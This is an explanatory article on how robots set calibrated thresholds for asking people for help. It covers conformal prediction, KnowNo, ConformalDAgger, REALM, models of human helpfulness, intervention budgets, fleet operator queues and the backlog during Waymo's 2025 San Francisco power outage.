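Posteriors, ensembles and kernel-variance heads all give a robot an uncertainty score, but the designer still has to choose the score at which the robot asks for help. The scores have no natural cut-off. The significance of one bit of entropy depends on the number of hypotheses, and the entropy value depends on the assumed β. Two robots can both report 0.5 bits while one is wrong once in 50 requests and the other once in five.

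To choose a threshold, the designer needs to know how often the robot has been wrong at different uncertainty scores. This requires a record of cases where somebody supplied the right answer. Conformal prediction uses such a record to set a threshold with a chosen error rate. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the technique makes no assumptions about the predictive model and minimal assumptions about the data.

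### Ranking 99 past cases

In split conformal prediction, the designer keeps some cases out of the robot's training for calibration. Suppose there are 99 of these calibration cases. In each, the robot assigned a probability to every possible place for the mug, and the owner then named the right place. The error score is 1 minus the probability the robot assigned to the right place, so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1.

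A designer who accepts a 10% error rate sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. With N cases and an accepted error rate of ε, the rank to take is

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. When a new request arrives, the robot goes through the possible places and keeps each one whose error score, if it were the right place, would be no higher than the threshold. The places it keeps form the prediction set.

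The 90% comes from ranking the new case's error score together with the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, the prediction set contains the right place. This holds however the robot computed its probabilities, even if they are badly overconfident.

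With fewer than nine cases, the robot would have to keep every option to meet a 10% target, because the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores. With 99 cases, the strictest possible target is 1%, which sets the threshold at the largest error score in the record.

The counting relies on the assumption of exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. This is true when the cases are independent draws from the same distribution. The assumption fails if laboratory staff supplied the calibration cases and a family then uses the robot, or if the owner's habits change. It also fails when the robot's earlier actions affect later cases.

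### Coverage is an average

Coverage of 90% is an average over all requests, and coverage can be much lower for some kinds of request. Suppose 80 of every 100 requests are clear and 20 are ambiguous. If the prediction set contains the right place for 79 of the clear requests and 11 of the ambiguous ones, coverage is 90%. But the set misses the right place for 45% of the ambiguous requests, where the robot most needs help.

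*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that guaranteeing coverage for each input separately is impossible for an arbitrary continuous distribution. A designer can calibrate clear and ambiguous requests separately if there are enough cases of each.

Coverage also does not measure how often the robot is wrong when it acts without asking. Suppose coverage is 90% over 100 requests, and the robot asks about 60 of them and acts on the other 40. If all ten misses are among those 40, a quarter of its unaided actions are wrong.

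The threshold depends on which cases happen to be in the calibration record. Across different sets of 99 cases, the true coverage would vary around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About one set in a hundred would give coverage below 82%.

### KnowNo: turning a plan into a multiple-choice question

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) apply this procedure to robots that plan with a language model. Their method, KnowNo, first required a suitable score. A language model's probability for a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length. Predictive entropy over all possible sentences would take many samples to estimate and would count two wordings of the same plan as different outcomes.

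They therefore have the model write four different next steps, labelled A to D, and add a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is right. Its probabilities for the five letters are the scores, so the length of each plan no longer affects them.

Suppose a robot with only three listed places assigns a probability of 0.45 to the dishwasher, 0.35 to the shelf, 0.15 to the desk and 0.05 to the unlisted option. If the threshold on the error score is 0.72, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The dishwasher and the shelf remain, so the robot asks the owner to choose between them. If only one option remains, the robot acts without asking. If none remains, it also calls for help.

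This rule can lead to a different decision than an entropy threshold. The probabilities in the example have an entropy of 1.68 bits. If they were 0.45, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15, the entropy would rise to 1.86 bits, but only the dishwasher would pass the cut-off. The robot would go to the dishwasher without asking, even though it estimates that the dishwasher is more likely to be wrong than right.

The coverage guarantee extends to task completion if the person always picks the right option when it is in the set and stops the robot when it is not. Because a calibration record can be unrepresentative by chance, Ren and colleagues choose a threshold strict enough that the promised success rate holds for 99% of records of 400 cases. For a 15% error target, they calibrate at about 11%. Labelling 400 cases took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

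### Tasks with several steps

In a longer task, each action changes what the robot faces next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Calibrating each step at 90% would also be too weak, since three independent steps would all be covered only 73% of the time. Ren and colleagues treat a whole task as one calibration case and score it by the step where the model gave the right option the lowest probability. If the right options had probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, the task's error score is 0.5.

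The resulting cut-off applies at every step. If the lowest of the three probabilities passes it, so do the other two, and the right option is in the set at every step. The robot can therefore build its sets one step at a time and keep the guarantee for the whole task. But it asks more questions in longer tasks, because the lowest of many probabilities tends to be lower than the lowest of a few, which lowers the cut-off.

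When several options are acceptable, such as a Coke or a Sprite for someone who wants a soda, the calibration uses the acceptable option with the highest probability. The multi-step guarantee also requires the person to pick the acceptable option that the model ranked highest, so the robot presents the options in order of rank.

### How often KnowNo asked

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with five alternatives. Simple Set adds options in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds the target success rate. At a 90% target, it would keep three options in the example above. Ensemble Set builds its set the same way, but it runs the model with 20 different prompts and uses the share of runs that chose each option as that option's probability. Prompt Set has the language model list the options that might be right, and Binary has it label its own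 plan "certain" or "uncertain". No Help always follows the most probable option.

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table. The instructions used indirect names, vague numbers or vague locations, and each method had 200 trials per setting. With a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo came closest overall. Prompt Set and Binary missed the target by more because the user can't set these methods' error rates. Ensemble Set did well at looser targets, but it needed 20 times as much computation, and sometimes none of its 20 runs chose the right option.

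KnowNo asked for help with 18% of the indirect names, 69% of the vague locations and 79% of the vague numbers. When Ren and colleagues used the probability of the whole sentence as the score in the same conformal procedure, those rates rose to 32%, 82% and 100%. With a worse score, people have to answer more questions, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

The table gives the results on real robots. One robot arm sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes, with a target of 75% over the whole task. A mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored and threw away objects, with a target of 85%. Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set until it planned as successfully as KnowNo in simulation, so that they could compare the help rates.

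| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | No Help | 41% | 38% | None |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of requests |
| Office kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of requests |
| Office kitchen | No Help | 62% | 51% | None |

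KnowNo needed 14 percentage points less help than Simple Set in both tasks, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so these rates are a poor guide to how often it would ask in everyday kitchen use.

In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because its movements succeeded only about 86% of the time. The guarantee covers the plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out, that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, and that the person answers correctly.

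Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen requests, without the robot, on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. It favoured options D and E over A and B. The right-plan rate was still 87%, but the help rate rose to 86%.

A guarantee on the average error rate still permits confident mistakes on individual requests. In one kitchen example, someone asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer when there were two sodas on the counter and two drawers below it. KnowNo kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot acted without asking. The person did mean the top drawer, but Ren and colleagues attribute the robot's confidence to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had meant the middle drawer, the mistake would have counted towards the permitted 15%.

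KnowNo also minimises help only in the sense that, if the model's probabilities are accurate, it gives the smallest average number of options in a set. An owner may care more about the number of interruptions, and the robot interrupts them whether the set has two options or four. Ren and colleagues leave maximising the number of one-option sets to future work.

### Successors to KnowNo

A better score means fewer questions at the same coverage, so some later work tries to improve it. *CoFineLLM* (2025) includes the conformal step when fine-tuning the language model, and reports smaller prediction sets and a lower help rate than its baselines. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) learns the error score itself and lets it depend on the context. This method runs on a mobile robot, on a small computer that uses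 less than 30 watts.

Yuan and colleagues' system chooses between acting, asking and learning. It uses a vision-language model to judge a policy's candidate actions from descriptions of their predicted outcomes, and applies conformal prediction to that model. The error score penalises the model for leaving any suitable option out of the prediction set. KnowNo is less strict, since it requires only one acceptable option in the set.

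The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls the size of KnowNo's set a statistical rule for seeking help, unlike an uncalibrated confidence threshold. It recommends calibrating estimates of plan feasibility separately from estimates of whether the robot needs help, because errors in the two have different consequences.

### Adapting to one user

All of these methods fix the threshold before the robot starts work. *Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) adapts the threshold to the person using the robot. The person steers a seven-jointed arm with a joystick that moves in only two directions, and a neural network predicts the joint movements they want. The network also outputs a lower and an upper bound for each joint. The conformal step then multiplies the distance to these bounds by a common factor, chosen from the errors observed so far.

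The factor depends on a working error rate, α_t, which starts at the target α = 0.1 and changes after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + 0.005(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the person's intended movement was outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it was inside (a hit). A miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which tends to widen the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches 10% even if the steps are not exchangeable.

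The network's own bounds were unreliable before recalibration. When the demonstrators had picked up a cup by either the lip or the handle, the bounds contained the intended movement only 52.7% of the time for a user who preferred the lip. Recalibration raised this to 92.6%. For a user who reached for objects by very indirect paths, coverage rose from 68.8% to 90.2%. For three people who were new to this kind of control and had their own expectations about which way to push the joystick, the original bounds covered less than 10% of intended movements. Recalibration brought coverage closer to 90%, but did not reach it because the recordings were short.

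Zhao and colleagues also compared the method with an ensemble of five networks. In a simple navigation game, the ensemble reached 81.7% coverage and the conformal method 92.7%. When a real arm grasped a cup by the handle, the ensemble reached 100% and the conformal method 93.8%, but the ensemble's intervals were about 17 times as wide. An ensemble's spread is not set to meet a target error rate, so it can be too narrow in one task and far too wide in another.

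The robot flags an input as doubtful when its interval is wider than a second threshold, which Zhao and colleagues set by hand for each task at values from 0.05 to 1.5. Prediction errors were significantly larger at flagged inputs than at the others, by a factor of 17 in the navigation game and a little under 2 in the cup task. The 10% target controls how often the intervals contain the right movement, but not how often the robot asks.

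The width also cannot distinguish people's differing preferences from imprecise demonstrations. In the handle task, the robot was least certain on the way to the cup, where many paths would work, and most certain at the handle, where precision matters. A robot that asked for help whenever it flagged uncertainty would interrupt people when a mistake would do little harm.

### Learning from occasional feedback

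The teleoperation method needs to know the intended movement at every step, but people correct a working robot only now and then. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, start from an online method called quantile tracking, which adjusts the threshold q directly:

q_{t+1} = q_t + γ(err_t − α)

Here γ is a step size, and err_t is 1 if the error score at step t exceeded q_t (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit). A miss raises the threshold and a hit lowers it slightly. With α = 0.1, one miss balances nine hits, so the threshold can stay level only if about one step in ten is a miss.

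Their extension, intermittent quantile tracking, handles missing feedback. If p_t is the probability of receiving feedback at step t, and obs_t is 1 when feedback arrives and 0 when it doesn't, the update is

q_{t+1} = q_t + (γ / p_t)(err_t − α) obs_t

Dividing by p_t weights each observed step to account for the unobserved ones. For example, if γ = 0.02, p_t = 0.2 and α = 0.1, then γ/p_t = 0.1. If the threshold is 0.05, an observed miss adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and raises it to 0.14, while an observed hit subtracts 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and lowers it to 0.04. Without feedback, the threshold stays at 0.05.

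If the robot asks at every step and always gets an answer, p_t is 1 and the changes are a fifth as large. A hit then lowers the threshold by 0.002, so it takes 45 hits to undo the 0.09 added by the earlier miss. With these settings, a robot that starts asking because of one miss would keep asking for some time.

Zhao and colleagues first tested the update on share prices, with the true price visible only 10% of the time. Coverage stayed near the 90% target and the intervals stayed narrow with small and medium step sizes, but the intervals could become very wide with a large one.

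### ConformalDAgger

ConformalDAgger uses intermittent quantile tracking in interactive imitation learning. The robot predicts an action and places an interval around it, tracking the lower and upper margins separately. If the interval is larger than a set size, the robot asks the expert to take over. The robot adjusts the margins immediately after each expert action and later adds the action to its retraining data.

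One line of the published description records a miss when the error is smaller than the margin, which would widen the interval every time the robot was right. Before use, it should be corrected to record a miss when the error is larger than the margin.

In the main simulation, a robot carried a cup to a goal, and at each step a simulated expert stepped in with 20% probability. One comparison method, EnsembleDAgger, relied on disagreement among three separately trained networks. In the episode when the expert switched to a different goal, the share of time under expert control rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30% with EnsembleDAgger.

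The expert's action was outside ConformalDAgger's interval in at most 40% of steps, and this rate later settled at about 20%. If three standard deviations of the ensemble count as EnsembleDAgger's interval, its rate reached 100% and settled at about 40%. The robot trained with ConformalDAgger also ended up closer to the expert's new behaviour. LazyDAgger asked for more interventions than ConformalDAgger.

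The set-up explains much of this difference. The robot observed only its own position and whether its gripper was open, and neither changed when the expert picked a new goal. Nothing in these observations would therefore make the three networks, all trained to reach the old goal, predict different actions. Only the expert's corrections could reveal the change, and of these two methods only ConformalDAgger used them immediately to update its uncertainty.

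The advantage was smaller or absent in the other simulations. When the goal moved in three stages, ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger asked about equally often at the first and last stages, and ConformalDAgger asked more at the second. When the expert kept the same goal, all the methods asked for little help and learned about equally well, although LazyDAgger asked slightly more. When the robot started from a new position, which changed its surroundings but not the expert, ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger again performed similarly.

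Zhao and colleagues then had a real robot arm wipe a line off a whiteboard with a sponge. The arm had learned from 50 demonstrations of straight strokes, and the expert then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger asked for considerably more help after the switch, while the versions of EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger, a further comparison method, asked for only slightly more. After retraining, ConformalDAgger produced the most distinct zigzag.

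This test provides little evidence about real ensembles, because its "ensemble" was three samples from one diffusion policy with a single set of weights. The demonstrations varied little while the sponge was touching the board, so the samples were probably similar there too. The zigzags were also compared by eye.

### Short tasks and missing feedback

The guarantee for ConformalDAgger concerns the long run, whereas most household tasks are short. With a constant step size and a constant probability of feedback p, Zhao and colleagues' bound on the gap between the actual and the target miss rate becomes

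gap ≤ (B + γ/p) / (γT)

where B is the largest possible error score and T is the number of steps. With the earlier values and B = 0.5, this equals 30/T. After 100 steps, the actual miss rate could be as high as 40% without breaking the guarantee. It takes 3,000 steps to bring the gap down to 1 percentage point.

ConformalDAgger also resets its margins at the start of every episode. In the simulation, each episode was two attempts of at most 100 steps each, so the robot never collected the long record that the guarantee depends on. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots work for limited periods, and they rely on the experiments to show that the method is useful in practice.

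Their proof averages over the random moments at which feedback arrives, so a single run can do worse than the bound. With a 20% chance of feedback at each step, about one run in nine gets no feedback in the first ten steps, and the threshold stays fixed during those steps even if the robot is wrong every time. If a robot never asks and its user never corrects it, it would keep its original threshold indefinitely.

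The proof also assumes that, in a given situation, the robot is equally likely to get feedback whether it is right or wrong. That held in the experiments, where interventions came at random, but people watching a robot mostly step in when they see a mistake. If an owner gave feedback only on mistakes, the threshold could only rise, and the robot would ask more and more often. A designer can reduce this bias by having the robot also request feedback at random moments.

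The interval size at which the robot asks is again set by hand. In the simulation, Zhao and colleagues chose 0.06 so that the robot would ask few questions before the expert changed goals. At 0.03, both ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger asked 70% to 80% of the time in the first episode, when nothing had changed. At 0.09, EnsembleDAgger failed to detect the new goal. ConformalDAgger adapted at every value from 0.03 to 0.15, but at 0.18 and above it sometimes failed to ask and had to rely on the expert to intervene. ConformalDAgger was therefore less sensitive to the threshold than EnsembleDAgger, but the threshold still determined how much work the expert had to do.

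The margins depend only on past feedback, so the interval is the same size whatever the camera shows. A robot that has hung ordinary mugs without being corrected will have a narrow interval when it first sees an unusual handle, and it will ask for help only after someone has corrected it. An ensemble or a kernel-variance head could prompt the robot to ask before its first mistake.

### Putting a conformal threshold on a Bayesian belief

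Conformal prediction can add a calibrated threshold to an existing uncertainty score, whether that score comes from a language model, an ensemble or a Bayesian posterior. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* points out that conformal prediction also works with older prediction models that don't learn from data.

For a posterior over places, the error score is 1 minus the posterior probability of the right place. After one nudge towards the dishwasher, the mug robot assigns probabilities of 0.6 to the dishwasher, 0.3 to the shelf and 0.1 to the third place. With a probability cut-off of 0.28, the dishwasher and the shelf remain, so the robot asks. After a second nudge, the probabilities are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Only the dishwasher remains, so the robot acts. If the robot checks its belief after every nudge, the designer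 should calibrate the cut-off on whole episodes, as KnowNo does for tasks with several steps.

Calibration also limits the damage from a poorly chosen β. With β = 5, one nudge gives the dishwasher a probability of 0.97 and the shelf 0.03. If owners often nudge the arm carelessly, the calibration record will contain many cases where the right place had a very low probability, which might lower the cut-off to 0.02. The shelf would then stay in the set and the robot would ask, even though its belief is as overconfident as before.

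A list of hypotheses that omits the right answer is harder to repair. If the mug belongs in the bin and the bin is not listed, the right answer has probability zero and the error score is 1. If this happens in ten or more of the 99 calibration cases, the 90th smallest score is also 1. The robot then keeps every listed place and always asks, but it never offers the bin. If it happens in only five cases, the threshold can stay low. The robot may then take a cracked mug to the dishwasher without asking, and the mistake falls within the permitted 10%.

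For a continuous quantity, the designer can divide each past error by the standard deviation of the belief at the time. Suppose the robot is predicting where on a shelf the owner wants the mug, and the 90th smallest of these ratios is 2.2. Its interval then extends 2.2 centimetres either side of its best guess when the standard deviation is 1 centimetre, and 8.8 centimetres when it is 4. An accurate Gaussian belief would need a factor of only 1.64, so the robot's belief is too narrow. Unlike the interval in ConformalDAgger, this one widens as soon as the robot meets something unfamiliar, provided the belief widens too.

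The same counting argument can set a threshold directly on posterior entropy. The designer collects 99 cases in which the robot's best guess was wrong and finds the tenth-lowest entropy among them. If future mistakes are exchangeable with these, a robot that asks whenever its entropy is at least that high will ask before at least 90% of its mistakes. If the robot is wrong on one request in ten, the designer needs about 990 labelled requests to collect 99 mistakes.

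How often such a robot asks depends on how well entropy separates its mistakes from its successes. After ten nudges towards the bin, the robot was wrong even though its entropy was 0.02 bits. If ten of the 99 mistakes had entropy that low, the threshold would be 0.02 bits or lower, and the robot would ask about almost everything.

Neither kind of threshold depends on how harmful a mistake would be. An error rate of 10% may be acceptable for putting away mugs, but not for emptying a mug that might hold somebody's medication. The designer can calibrate dangerous requests separately with a target of 1%, which requires at least 99 labelled examples of such requests, or weigh each question by its value of information.

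## Fitting requests to the people who answer them

A robot with a well-calibrated threshold can still ask an owner who is on the phone, doesn't know the answer, or is tired of its questions. It can also request the wrong kind of help, such as asking the owner to take over its controls when a one-word answer would have been enough. The entropy of the robot's belief is the same in all these cases because the belief is about the task, so the designer also has to model the helper for the robot to get useful help.

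### Choosing the form of help

*REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) lets a robot choose between four options. It can carry on alone, offer the person a choice between a few paths, let them correct one aspect of the movement, or let them steer it remotely with full control (teleoperation). The robot estimates how much uncertainty about its actions each option would leave, then penalises the options that demand more work.

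It starts by drawing 50 possible movements from its policy, a diffusion model. If it carries on alone, the remaining uncertainty is the differential entropy of these samples at each time step. For a choice, it sorts the movements into clusters and averages the entropy within them. For a correction, it finds the direction in which the samples vary most and replaces their spread in that direction with the small error of a person's hand. For teleoperation, it replaces the spread in every direction, so the result is the same constant in every situation. The score of option m is

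V(m) = λ_m (h_max − h_m) / (h_max − h_min)

where h_m is the entropy left after that kind of help, averaged over the time steps. h_max is the entropy of actions spread evenly over the whole possible range, h_min is the entropy left after teleoperation, and the penalty factor λ_m is lower for options that need more effort. Because the score uses only differences in entropy, it doesn't depend on the unit of length.

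Suppose the robot must choose a sideways position and a height for the mug, each within a range of 100 centimetres. A person's hand and the policy, when it is confident, both have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre in each direction. The scores below use the factors from Hagenow and Shah's user study: 1 for no help, 0.954 for a choice, 0.885 for a correction and 0.862 for teleoperation.

| Sampled positions | No help | Choice of two | Correction | Teleoperation |
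|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to one point | **1.00** | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Two tight groups, 40 cm apart | 0.89 | **0.95** | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| One height, spread evenly over 40 cm sideways | 0.64 | 0.72 | **0.89** | 0.86 |
| Spread evenly over 40 cm in both directions | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.57 | **0.86** |

Hagenow and Shah first tested the estimates in simulation, without people, on paths where they had added a known kind of uncertainty at each point. The robot picked the matching option at 86% of the time steps that needed no help, 81% of those that needed a correction and 87% of those that needed teleoperation. It flagged every choice between paths before reaching it.

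Ten people then worked with a real arm that picked up a key-shaped part, fitted it into a holder and dropped it into a red or blue bin. The robot had no camera, so only the person could see where the part lay, how the holder was turned and which bin was correct. Participants also used a comparison version that gave them full control whenever the variance of its actions passed a threshold. Everyone completed the task with both versions. The task took significantly less time and less input with REALM, and seven of the ten preferred it, but ratings of workload and usability did not differ significantly. The reduction in input was predictable because the measure counted a step of teleoperation as five times the work of a step of correction. The reduction in time is better evidence, although the task included one point of uncertainty to suit each kind of help.

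REALM assumes that variation in the policy means the robot needs help, and that the person it asks knows what to do. A delivery robot trained on examples of people going around a box on either side would therefore ask passers-by to choose a side, even though nobody cares which one it takes. Hagenow and Shah accept this, and argue that a needless request does less harm if it requires little of the person.

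### Whether anyone will help

REALM's penalties depend on the kind of help and are the same for every helper. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) instead predicted whether a particular person would help at a particular moment. In their online study, 140 people each played an office worker hurrying between rooms in a virtual building, and a simulated mail robot asked them to lead it to its destination. People led it to the right room after 29.3% of requests, clicked "can't help" after 21.3% and ignored 45.3%.

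The fitted model gives the probability of help as 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), with

f = h − 0.05 − 5.90 b − 8.60 b r

Here h is the person's underlying helpfulness, which averages zero across people and has a standard deviation of 2.4. Busyness, b, is the least time the person needs to reach their next task divided by the time they have. The last variable, r, is the share of recent meetings at which the robot asked for help. With r at 0.4, the formula gives these probabilities:

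| Person | Free time (b = 0) | Just enough time to help (b = 1/7) | Just enough time for their own task (b = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more helpful than average | 92% | 74% | 32% |
| Average | 49% | 20% | 4% |
| One standard deviation less helpful | 8% | 2% | 0.4% |

Request frequency (r) appears in the model only multiplied by busyness (b), so frequent requests make busy people less willing to help but don't affect people with time to spare.

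These probabilities change what a question is worth. When the mug robot had to choose between three places, a reliable answer was worth 0.4. If the same odds applied and the robot acted on its best guess whenever someone ignored it, asking an average person with just enough time to help would be worth 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.08, while asking a more helpful person in the same position would be worth 0.30. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the robot should ask only the more helpful person.

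The robot cannot observe h, so it keeps a posterior over it for each person and updates it after every request. Asking a stranger therefore has a further benefit, because their reaction shows whether they are worth asking again. Nanavati and colleagues slowed the updates because their model mispredicted 22% of people's reactions and a single refusal may have nothing to do with the person's character.

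Another 100 people then played the game with a robot that used the full model and with one of two simpler robots, meeting each robot 20 times. One simpler robot ignored differences between people, and the other ignored how busy people were and how often it asked for help.

| Average per person | Full model | Ignores individuals | Ignores circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7.8 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
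| Requests without help | 3.9 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Correct rooms reached | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The differences in requests and refusals were significant, but those in rooms reached were not. The model's clearest benefit was therefore fewer pointless interruptions. Real people made all the decisions, but the software told the robot exactly how busy they were. A physical robot would have to estimate this from clues such as walking speed or calendar entries.

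A robot that seeks out helpful people also gives them more work. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this burden could fall disproportionately on women, because people tend to expect women to be more helpful. They suggest penalising the robot for asking the same person repeatedly.

### Whether the help would make a difference

Help may achieve nothing even when the helper is willing. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an exploring robot to time its requests by their likely effect. A remote operator helps the robot by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for it to head towards. A neural network uses the robot's recent movement, the area it has covered and the obstacles nearby to estimate the long-run reward from asking and from carrying on. They trained the network on 134 recorded simulator runs and added simulated interventions, and also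 trained it to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and after help.

The reward could encourage the robot to ask for help when it was about to recover anyway, because any progress after a requested intervention earns more than 6 points, while progress at an ordinary step earns 1. Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help to check whether interventions mattered. On average, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

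In the first comparison, simulated users responded to every request immediately. With users modelled on experts, the robot explored 232 square metres, compared with 199 under a fixed rule that raised an alert whenever the robot stood still or stopped covering new ground. With users modelled on novices, it explored 217, compared with 190 under the fixed rule. The best rival method that learned from the same data reached 224 with the simulated experts and 206 with the simulated novices.

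Twenty real people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors while checking the labels on photographs it had taken. Each completed three ten-minute sessions.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

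The learned timing was significantly better than the fixed rule on all four measures. Participants' trust in the robot and their ratings of how useful the alerts were did not differ significantly between the two. Most participants were novices. None tried the rival learned methods, so the study shows an advantage over a simple rule but can't isolate the effect of this training method. The network also received no measure of how busy the operator was, although participants said alerts helped most when they were focused on the photographs.

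### A budget for interruptions

An operator may prefer to set a limit on interruptions in advance. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) turns this limit into thresholds for interactive imitation learning. The robot scores each situation for novelty, measured as the variance across an ensemble of policies, and for risk, its estimated chance of failing at the task. If the limit is 1%, the robot sets each threshold so that only 1% of the situations it has visited scored higher, and it requests help when either score exceeds its threshold. Control returns to the robot only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk has fallen below the median, which prevents control from switching back and forth.

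The budget limits how often interventions start, not how long they last. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the robot requested help because of novelty at 1.15% of steps and because of risk at 0.79%. Each rate is near the budget, but their sum is almost double it. During training, people intervened less often with ThriftyDAgger than with SafeDAgger (0.88 versus 3.89 times per successful attempt) but performed more actions (43.6 versus 19.8).

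Which of these matters more depends on how long it takes to switch tasks. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

B = C (L + I)

where C is the number of interventions, I is the average number of actions in each, and L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back. They tested this trade-off with ten people who supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching memory game whenever no robot needed help.

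| Average per session | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions in total | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Burden if each switch costs 10 steps | 455 | 320 | 258 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

When the same people had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks, and nobody had time for the game.

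A budget does not guarantee a low error rate. With thresholds set this way, a robot that is almost always right and one that is often wrong both request help in their most unusual 1% of situations. Because the thresholds come from past situations, a sudden change in conditions can push far more than 1% of new situations above them. Requests will then exceed the budget when the operator is least able to cope.

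### Few operators and many robots

Companies that run fleets of robots share a small team of remote operators among the robots. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives every robot a priority score at each step and sends any free operator to the highest-scoring robot that has no helper. Operators stay with a robot for a minimum time, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if an operator is free.

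The proposed method sends human help first to robots that have stopped completely, then to the most uncertain robots, and then to those most likely to get stuck. It measures uncertainty by ensemble variance, or by the entropy of the network's output when the robot has a fixed list of actions. Early in training, it leaves stopped robots idle, because steering a few working robots improves the shared policy more than restarting many bad ones.

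Hoque and colleagues judge each method by its return on human effort, which is the fleet's total reward divided by the time people spend helping, adjusted for the numbers of robots and people. They ran experiments with 100 simulated robots and with four real arms that two people supervised over the internet. Their method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. But the return can be high even when a few robots wait a long time for help. They also assume that all operators are equally skilled.

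Waiting times grow steeply as operators approach full capacity. Suppose one operator needs two minutes per request on average, and requests arrive at random and vary in length. In the standard queueing model, 20 requests an hour lead to an average wait of 4 minutes, and 27 lead to an average wait of 18 minutes. Above 30, the queue grows for as long as that rate continues.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi service, had a backlog of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost power and described videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but occasionally ask a person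 for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily paused its service in the area and directed the cars to pull over.

The company doesn't say how many requests there were, how long the cars waited for answers or how many people were answering, so outsiders can't tell how much of the disruption the backlog caused. It says the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Its remedy was to send information about regional outages to the whole fleet so that the cars can cross dark junctions more decisively.

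This fits the cause, because many cars were uncertain about the same thing at the same time. Simple queueing models assume that requests arrive independently, and tuning a threshold on ordinary days won't reveal that such a surge can happen. A designer can group requests that share a cause, so that one answer serves many robots. The designer can also give each robot somewhere safe to wait, since a car can't wait in a junction for ten minutes the way a robot holding a mug can wait where it is.

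### What a question tells the person

A robot's question also shapes what the person answering believes about the robot. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that knows it should stack the dishes but doesn't know how high to carry them. To learn the height efficiently, it shows the person one movement that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and doesn't stack them. The answer is informative, but the person concludes that the robot is still confused about stacking.

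They model the person as a Bayesian observer who infers the robot's knowledge from its last few questions. If every option in a question stacks the dishes, the observer takes stacking as settled, and if the heights differ, the observer takes height as the open issue. The robot then picks the question with the highest value of

information gain + λ × (probability the observer gives to what the robot really knows)

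where λ sets how much weight the robot puts on being understood. For the dishes, such a question would show two movements that both end with a proper stack, one of which carries the dishes higher on the way.

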